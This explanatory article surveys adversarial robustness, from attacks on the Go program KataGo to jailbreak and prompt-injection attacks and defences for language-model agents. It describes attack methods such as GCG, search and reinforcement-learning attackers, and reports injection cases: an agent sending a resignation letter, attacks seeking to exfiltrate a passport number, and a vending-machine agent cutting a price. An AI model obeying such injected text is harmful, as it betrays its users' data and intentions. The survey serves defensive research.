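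Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 by 11 board, giving White a 79.9% chance of winning when Black was ahead. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White 1.7%.

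Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more favourable result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack succeeded 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original attacker, then did worse against a new attacker they trained.

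KataGo itself moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against them, and the earlier transformer shows that stronger ordinary play would not be enough to establish that they can resist one.

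### Would more rounds have closed the gap?

Nine rounds may have been too few. One reader of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* commented that KataGo might have nearly the right concept, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or that there might always be another exploit, however many its developers fix.

If the attacks were running out, each new one should have taken more compute to train than the last. The table gives the compute used in each round and the most search the Go program used against the attacker during training.

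| Round | Retraining KataGo, GPU-days | Training the attacker, GPU-days | Most KataGo visits in the attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Attacks did become harder after the third round. The fifth attacker took more than three times as much training as the first and never got beyond 32 visits. The two separately trained attackers also stalled against high levels of search, at which the original attacker had won 97% of games against the unprotected network.

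The ninth attacker's success weakens this evidence. It beat every earlier version of KataGo, even when they used a lot of search. These included the versions on which the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers had stalled, so those attackers had missed weaknesses that were still there. The researchers had also cut short the training of the sixth and eighth attackers to save computing time. Progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search.

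The attacks on KataGo's official networks did not require more compute over time. The third attack took 293 GPU-days of extra training, about a quarter as much as each of the first two, although its target had received the most adversarial training. The comparison is rough because the later attackers built on the first one and the researchers had improved their methods.

More rounds would probably have increased the compute needed to beat KataGo, especially when it had a large search budget, but these figures don't show how many rounds it would take to exhaust the attacks. The defender also has to find each attack before training on it, and over the nine rounds this took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist the attacks.

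Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate many different attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations where a game-playing program fails, without training an attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) automates a similar contest for language models, in which the attacker and the defenders train together.

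### Why average skill did not bring robustness

KataGo's developers had advantages that the developers of image classifiers lack. Go's rules determine who has won, so nobody has to decide whether an altered input should keep its old label. The game can be simulated perfectly, so once an attack is known, developers can generate any number of training games. Go also doesn't force a choice between ordinary and worst-case performance, since perfect play would be best for both. But KataGo's developers lacked enough different attacks to train on, and a network that could generalize from a few of them.

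Self-play can leave a weakness in place, even though the opponent is always trying to win and idealised versions of the method provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. KataGo's only opponent was a copy of itself, with the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither copy can attack a ring, neither learns to defend one, so average results in self-play can keep improving while the weakness remains. Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger at ordinary Go. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead.

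Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Greater ability also helps somewhat. Of ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. On very small boards, where KataGo plays almost perfectly, neither the ring nor the gift attack worked. This may partly be because the attackers had trained mostly on full-size boards, but near-perfect play also leaves few mistakes to exploit. On a full-size board, KataGo is far better than any human but still plays imperfectly enough that a novice-level program can beat it.

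## Language models trained on collected attacks

KataGo's developers had to learn about each new attack before they could train on it. Language model developers have the same problem, with far more possible inputs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) compares it to "whack-a-mole", because developers train against known jailbreaks and attackers then find new ones. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve published language model defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

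### Training on examples of attacks

The simplest defence against jailbreaks is refusal training. Developers collect harmful requests, including known jailbreaks, pair each one with a refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make the refusal more likely.

Prompt injection requires different training, because the model should continue the user's task and ignore instructions in the material it reads. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes two such defences. StruQ separates the user's instruction from the outside material and trains the model on prompts in this format, some of which contain injections. SecAlign adds preference training, which raises the probability of the answer to the user's instruction relative to the answer to the injected one. Meta SecAlign is a large model trained this way.

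### R2D2: updating the attacks during training

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, introduced a method called R2D2 that applies the min-max idea of PGD training to text. Its inner attack is GCG, a gradient-guided search for a string of tokens that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen harmful text. GCG needs about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights, far too long to repeat at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and improves a few at a time:

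1. It draws 8 attacks from the pool.
2. It runs five more steps of GCG on each, against the model's current weights.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the sum of three losses.
4. After every 50 updates, it replaces 20% of the pool with new starting points.

Two of the losses use the attacked prompt $x$. If $t$ is the harmful text that the attack aims for, $r$ a fixed refusal, and $f(t\mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to $t$, they are

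$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log f(r\mid x).$$

The first loss is 2.30 when the harmful text has a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 when it has a probability of 0.1. The third loss is computed on ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful.

The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Running GCG in full for all 4,000 draws would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. The faster method produces weaker attacks, because each place in the pool receives about 110 GCG steps over the whole run, while a full attack takes 500.

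GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 30.2% against the next most robust model. The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG. Later tests in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also show this, comparing R2D2 with a related model that had only refusal training. GCG's success rate was 7.8% against R2D2, 81 points lower than against the other model. Two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 59.9% and 68.7% of the time against R2D2, only 10 and 17 points lower. Like an image classifier trained on L∞ attacks, R2D2 is therefore less robust to attacks unlike those used in its training.

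### Circuit breakers: training on harmful outputs

Zou and colleagues designed a method called circuit breakers to avoid having to predict attacks. Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, but the researchers reasoned that the model must pass through similar internal states to write it. Circuit breakers disrupt those states, so developers need to collect harmful answers instead of attacks.

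Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Both process the same text, and the program records their activations, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next. If $h$ is the original's activations and $h'$ those of the model in training, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\Big(0,\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\Big),\qquad L_{\text{harmless}}=\|h-h'\|_2.$$

The fraction is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction until the model can no longer continue coherently, and it keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. The first loss has all the weight at the start of training, and the two losses have equal weight by the end.

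Zou and colleagues' method cut Llama-3-8B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests across ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a test of conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. They presented this as robustness to unforeseen attacks. They had not trained on any of the attacks, but they had used some fixed ones to choose the method's settings.

Developers still have to foresee the kinds of harm they want to prevent. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harmful answers at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the one used in training. The researchers also designed the method for single questions, not long conversations.

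A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate with a few simple changes to an attack that Zou and colleagues had used in their own tests. The attack alters the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, so a user who can only type text cannot run it. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to text attacks.

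### Latent adversarial training: attacking the activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, kept the min-max objective but moved the attack inside the model. They split the network into a first part $f$, which turns the input into activations, and a second part $g$, which turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

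$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The only difference from PGD training is that the change $\delta_i$ applies to the activations instead of the input. Any attack, known or unknown, has to work by changing the activations, so the training program can push them into a harmful state without first finding an input that does so. This also removes a difficulty with text, because activations, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. No real input could produce some of the resulting states, so the training covers more than it needs to.

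Casper and colleagues got their best results with an image classifier, which they tested on 18 attacks from the collection by Kaufmann and colleagues. They scored each method by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training on the pixels did. For a text classifier facing attacks written by people, the advantage was only about 1%.

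Casper and colleagues taught a 7-billion-parameter chat model to produce undesirable text, then measured how well further training removed this behaviour. Latent training did better on one data set and about the same on another. They did not test jailbreaks, and the results depended heavily on which layer they attacked. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the changes towards particular harmful behaviours. Neither version was among the twelve defences in the October 2025 re-test.

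### Four families of attack

Nasr and colleagues used attacks that all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the model's responses, selects the best attempts and uses them to make the next ones. The four families differ in how they produce new attempts:

- Gradient attacks use the model's gradient to choose tokens. They remain unreliable on text, and Nasr and colleagues used one against only one defence.
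- Reinforcement learning attacks train a second language model, whose weights change to favour attempts that score well.
- Search attacks ask a language model to improve on earlier attempts but leave its weights alone. The limit was 800 queries to the defended system.
- Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand, because an attack can also learn to fool an automatic scorer. In one case, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence.

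### Results for the twelve defences

The table gives the highest success rate of an automated attack on each defence. The rates for the four detectors and for the prompting defences tested with search attacks are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rate for MELON is for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted parts of the prompt | search | 99 |
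| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after outside material | search | 95 |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective text to the prompt | reinforcement learning | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | disrupts activations that lead to harmful answers | reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | trains on marked-off instructions and data | reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model to prefer the user's instruction | search | 96 |
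| Protect AI | detects injections with a separate model | search | 90 |
| PromptGuard | detects injections with a separate model | search | 94 |
| PIGuard | detects injections with a separate model | search | 71 |
| Model Armor | detects injections with a separate model | search | 90 |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether outside text disrupts a secret task | reinforcement learning | over 80 |
| MELON | runs the model again without the user's request | search | 95 |

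The tests differed between defences, so the rates cannot be used to rank them. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same without the defence.

The Meta SecAlign paper reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for AI agents. Nasr and colleagues found that the fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, the model Meta SecAlign was built from, and 5% of the time on Meta SecAlign. The search attack succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, respectively. The training still made the search attack harder, raising the median number of queries needed for a first success from 14 to 37.

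Without any added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search attack succeeded on 75% of tasks. A developer who added a useless defence to this model and tested it with only the fixed attack could have measured a 0% attack success rate and credited the defence.

Two of the detectors, Protect AI and PIGuard, also made the agent much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either detector. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the twelve defences, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would still do so if its developers reduced its false alarms to an acceptable level.

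### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare human attackers with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search attack succeeded on 69% of these combinations, and the human attackers succeeded on all of them.

The comparison favours people, because up to about 500 of them tried each combination and it counted as broken if any one succeeded, while the automated search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the automated search. The narrow gap between the best person and the automated search suggests that automated attacks were catching up by late 2025.

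Most submissions in the competition failed, even against models without a defence. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1% to 0.4%, though persistent attackers still got through. On the task used to test PromptGuard, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it for five of the six models.

### Why fixed attack sets mislead

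Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to overfitting to small collections of known attacks. Attackers look for cases outside the training set, whereas people do not choose their spelling mistakes to evade a spelling checker, so a checker trained on too few mistakes will still catch some new ones. Testing on the same kind of collection hides the problem. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

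Image classifiers gained lasting robustness only from training that searched for new adversarial examples at every step. For language models, such a search may not be enough. R2D2 already updates its attacks with GCG during training, but GCG explores only some of the possible wordings, and the trained model still complied with most harmful requests after another language model had rewritten them.

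Overfitting to attacks also explains the failures of StruQ and Meta SecAlign better than that of circuit breakers, which had no attacks in its training data. Its developers assumed that every route to a harmful answer passes through the internal states they had disrupted, but the reinforcement learning attack evidently found routes that did not.

### Limits of the re-test

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources and did not try to measure how much computation each defence took to break. This matters little for the search attack, which needed a median of 13 to 110 queries to first succeed, depending on the model and defence. The reinforcement learning attacks used more computation. For each request or task, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts and updated its weights across sessions.

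The attackers also had information that real ones may lack. In the search attacks on detectors, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Against MELON, the attacker's success rate was 95% with full knowledge of the design and still 76% without it.

The researchers tested most defences one at a time, while companies usually combine several. They also paired Meta SecAlign with each of the external defences. Adding PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 96% to 64%, Model Armor reduced it to 82% and MELON to 84%, but the other four made almost no difference, so no pair was secure. The results do not cover larger combinations, such as a trained model behind the misuse classifiers that companies run.

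Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside material. Most of their attacks would have failed against such a system because an injected instruction cannot add a step to the plan. These systems cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) warned that defences outside the model were still being tested on fixed benchmarks and not against an attacker who knew how they worked.

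One test from April 2026 did use an adaptive attacker against a defence outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to protect secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result probably does not extend to jailbreaks, because code can search for a known secret but harmful advice can take any wording.

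### Keeping activations consistent

Activation consistency training (ACT) has had better results against adaptive attackers. Shah and colleagues, in May 2026, applied it to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with an attacked version. Training pulls the model's activations on the attacked prompt towards those of the original model on the clean one:

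$$L_{\text{ACT}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h'_{\ell,t}(\text{attacked})-h_{\ell,t}(\text{clean})\big\|^2.$$

The sums run over all layers $\ell$ and the tokens $t$ that both prompts share at the end, usually about six, just before the model begins to reason. If the activations there match, the model should reason as if the attack were absent. ACT uses the model's existing response to the plain request, so unlike circuit breakers, it does not need a new target state for harmful requests.

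Shah and colleagues compared ACT with training the model to give an attacked prompt the same reasoning and answer it gave the clean version. They trained a new reinforcement learning attacker against each defended model. Before the models received defensive training, such attackers succeeded nearly every time on all five. ACT reduced jailbreak success to nearly zero on three of them.

The results for prompt injection were weaker. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker succeeded in 37.0% of cases against ACT and 57.4% against output training. Output training had looked better on fixed attacks. On one benchmark, 4.4% of them succeeded, compared with 29.6% for ACT, so a developer who used only that benchmark would have chosen the weaker defence. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither method was robust. On Phi-4-reasoning, output training was more robust but made the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

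The ACT model seems to decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with text that argued for compliance, the ACT model still refused, while the output-trained model often complied.

The jailbreak attackers may have been too similar to the training data. Shah and colleagues made or collected the training jailbreaks with a method in which a language model rewrites the request, partly using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The jailbreak attacker was another Qwen model of that size, and it started from examples made with the same method. The prompt injection attacker was smaller, and its only goal was to make the answer begin with a fixed word. ACT has not been tested against attackers who can use the model's gradients. Shah and colleagues also did not test it on agents that use tools or in a human competition.

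### AttentionSwitch

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu et al., 2026) changes even less of the model. It leaves all the weights unchanged and scales the outputs of some attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. For each selected head, a small function computes a positive number $\alpha$ from the head's input and multiplies the head's output by it, which weakens the head if $\alpha$ is below 1 and strengthens it if $\alpha$ is above 1. Training chooses the heads and the functions together, and the method worked best with about 20% to 30% of the heads.

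In the larger of two training runs, Obidov and colleagues used 60 harmful prompts and 60 harmless ones. The harmful prompts were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and GCG attacks. The test had 2,115 new prompts from nine kinds of attack, six of them absent from training. The average rejection rate rose from 43.2% to 97.4% for OpenChat-3.5 and reached at least 98.5% for the other three models. The share of harmless prompts that the models answered fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that had all their weights fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same 120 prompts also rejected at least 97% of attacks, but they answered only 10% to 24% of harmless prompts.

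These results suggest that a few well-chosen changes can carry over to new kinds of attack. But an attack that is new to a defence is easier to resist than one that someone has refined against it. R2D2 and circuit breakers also had good reported results across many attacks before anyone tried stronger ones on them. AttentionSwitch dates from November 2026, and nobody appears to have published a re-test of it with reinforcement learning or human attackers yet.

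### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model becomes more robust when it reasons longer before answering. They used o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for the tasks, and gave the models no information about the attacks. For arithmetic problems with misleading instructions and web pages with injected instructions, the attacks' success rates fell towards zero in most settings as reasoning time increased. Longer reasoning also improved ordinary performance, which adversarial training usually lowers.

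More reasoning clearly helped only on tasks with an unambiguous rule. On requests for harmful information, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It usually rephrased the request to hide any harmful intent, and OpenAI's policy might then allow an answer. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule but can't make up for developers not having written the rule clearly.

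Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it would reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Of the prompts that succeeded at other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning about doubled the number of attempts a skilled attacker needed, a much smaller gain in robustness than in the arithmetic tests.

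An attacker can also target the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found prompts that made the models reason less, which left o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning made smaller open models more robust, but found that it consistently made them less robust if the attacker could see the reasoning.

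Reasoning and adversarial training may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, for example because their developers trained them on attacked data. If so, longer reasoning will not make up for a lack of such training.

Zaremba and colleagues gave their automated attacker on text at most 25 attempts and did not train an attacker by reinforcement learning. In the later re-test, people still found a successful attack in every challenge, even though some models could use up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

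### Prompt injection in November 2026

Newer models are harder to attack but still not secure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including itself. The attacker could not see the defender's reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust defender, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. In the 2025 re-test, the search attack had succeeded on every task against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

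## AI agents retrained continually on newly found attacks

Companies that deploy AI agents now attack their own models automatically and retrain them on the attacks that succeed. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Attacks that worked 92% of the time against the previous model worked 18% of the time against the new one, but an attack adapted to Gemini 2.5 still succeeded in up to 94.6% of cases. OpenAI has since put far more computation into the same method. In September 2026 it reported that its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on 0.21% of attempts, though attacks collected by an outside company succeeded considerably more often.

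### An email with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's unread email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to add a lunch on Friday to the calendar. The user never asked for this, so the agent should at most mention it in the summary. If the agent can edit the calendar, it might add the lunch anyway.

The model receives the request and the email as one long text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains that current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions they should trust from data they should not. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help here, because an instruction about a lunch isn't harmful. A real attacker would use the same weakness to make the agent forward private messages or send money.

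### The retraining loop

StruQ and Meta SecAlign trained models on a prepared set of injections. With an attacker inside the training loop, the set keeps growing:

1. The developers choose a task, a place where an outsider's text could enter, and an unwanted action for the attacker to aim at.
2. An automated attacker writes a text for that place, sees how the agent responds, and revises the text.
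3. A program checks whether the agent took the unwanted action, and saves the successful attacks.
4. The developers train the model on these cases to complete the user's task and ignore the inserted instruction.
5. The attacker starts again on the retrained model.

*PIPETTE* (2026) describes pairing automated attacks with retraining as common industry practice, because writing injections by hand does not scale. The updates resemble those made to image classifiers as new attacks become known one at a time, except that here the defender also has to find the attacks.

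### Gemini 2.5

In Google DeepMind's tests, the conversation contained a private item, such as a passport number, and the attacker wanted the agent to send it out. The attacker could plant text in an email or a calendar event but did not know the private item in advance. The aim was therefore a single text $x$ that works across many conversations:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,x),d)\big].$$

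Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ the private data and $M$ the model. $A$ equals 1 if the model's response sends $d$ to the attacker in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues approximated the average with invented conversations and measured success on other conversations that the attacker had not used.

The evaluation used three automated attacks. TAP has a language model write branching variations of an attack and drops the weak ones. Actor-Critic uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to an attack and keeps those that make success more likely. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

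To build the training data, the researchers gave another model successful attacks from all three methods as examples, and it produced thousands more. To get a safe response to each attack, they added a warning about private data to the end of the prompt, let the model answer again, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A separate classifier removed any answer that did not fit the user's request. The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 on the remaining pairs of attacks and responses, and also trained it adversarially with reinforcement learning.

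The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the best attack of each kind extracted a passport number. The researchers ran the attacks from scratch against each model. The adversarial training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
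| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, but the fall varies widely between attacks. Training almost eliminated the attack that relies on random tokens, while the success rate of TAP, which writes ordinary language, fell by only 5.4 points on the calendar tool. TAP also found its best attack on that tool after 2,160 queries, half as many as against Gemini 2.0.

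The researchers measured the fall from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts, using attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. They say that without the adaptive attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. Even the adaptive results may overstate it, because the training data came from the same three attack methods. Shi and colleagues call any protection against other methods "unquantifiable".

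Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides its adversarial training, so the table does not isolate the effect of that training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the new model's greater ability made natural-language attacks harder to stop, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's instructions. Over more than a year of testing successive Gemini models, they did not see robustness improve as much as general ability.

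Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already cut the rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so in this scenario one sentence in the prompt lowered it much more than the training did. The researchers expect that the warning overfits to their simple test, in which the attacker wants a single extra action, so it is unlikely to work as well elsewhere. It also interferes when a user does want the agent to share private data.

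Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. Shi and colleagues report that it did not noticeably reduce the usefulness of Gemini 2.5, which matched other leading models on a public leaderboard of user preferences at its launch. They did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without it, so it may still have made Gemini 2.5 slightly less useful.

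### The Atlas browser agent

Atlas is a web browser from OpenAI with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to users, so its attacker gets more information from each attempt than an outsider could.

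In one case, the attacker placed a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive, and never wrote the reply. Some attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks, prioritizing those it failed to resist, and released the retrained version to all Atlas users in December 2025. The company also used the attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model, and it can feed attacks seen in real use into the same process. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, so its account doesn't show how well the process works.

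### Training the attacker and defenders together

The attacker's successor, GPT-Red, trains at the same time as the models it attacks. According to *GPT-Red*, the attacker receives a task, a malicious goal and one place to insert text in each round, such as a web page or a tool's response. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider could not reach. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

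OpenAI's researchers compared the learning attacker with two simpler ones in a smaller experiment. One was a language model that received no training during the run, and the other was the same kind of model but could test its drafts. Defenders that trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust at the end.

When the attacker trained against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against several models with different weaknesses encouraged more varied attacks. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. Researchers had recommended this kind of varied opponent population after KataGo's self-play left it vulnerable to the ring attack.

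The final training run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than the human participants had, whereas people had beaten automated search in the October 2025 re-test. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

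OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole types of task, including agentic coding. The model's resistance on the held-out material rose to between 50% and 89%. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in a class that GPT-Red had discovered only late in its training, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

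### Attack success rates in 2026

The results in the table come from developers' own system cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and the browser tests of Opus 4.8 from May. The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 5 and the Gray Swan result for Opus 4.8. Gray Swan is a security firm that collects attacks through public competitions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's result against GPT-Red, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the rest.

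| Model | Test | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | browser, one attempt, no safeguards | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | browser, one attempt, with safeguards | 0.5 |
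| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, average per attempt | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, average per attempt | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 8.5 |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

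These rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface, the attacker's chance of success more than quadrupled between the first attempt and the 200th. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, so the table does not show that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra.

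The two tests of Astra can be compared more closely. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of 18, but the rate on Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of only about three. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

$$1-(1-0.0021)^{15}\approx 3.1\%.$$

The average would be lower still if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. Gray Swan's 8.5% is nearly three times as high, so its attacks must work better on Astra than GPT-Red's do. Some of the difference is probably because Gray Swan chose which attacks to include. But one would also expect a difference if the model had trained against GPT-Red and not against the people behind Gray Swan's attacks.

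Gray Swan's attacks come from competitions held in or before April 2026, months before Astra's release. They come from outside OpenAI, but nobody had adapted them to Astra. Adaptive attackers still succeed more often against other recent models. In the November 2026 tests of Gemini 4 Argon, an attacker with the largest budget succeeded about a third of the time.

### What the attacker does not find

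The loop can remove only the weaknesses that its attacker finds. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that an attacker can reach a high success rate by using one trick in every scenario, and that training on these attacks then teaches the defender to recognise only one pattern. Recent methods reward attackers for varying their wording, according to *PIPETTE*, but the reworded attacks may still use the same trick. KataGo's nine rounds of retraining had this problem, since every new attacker won with another version of the ring.

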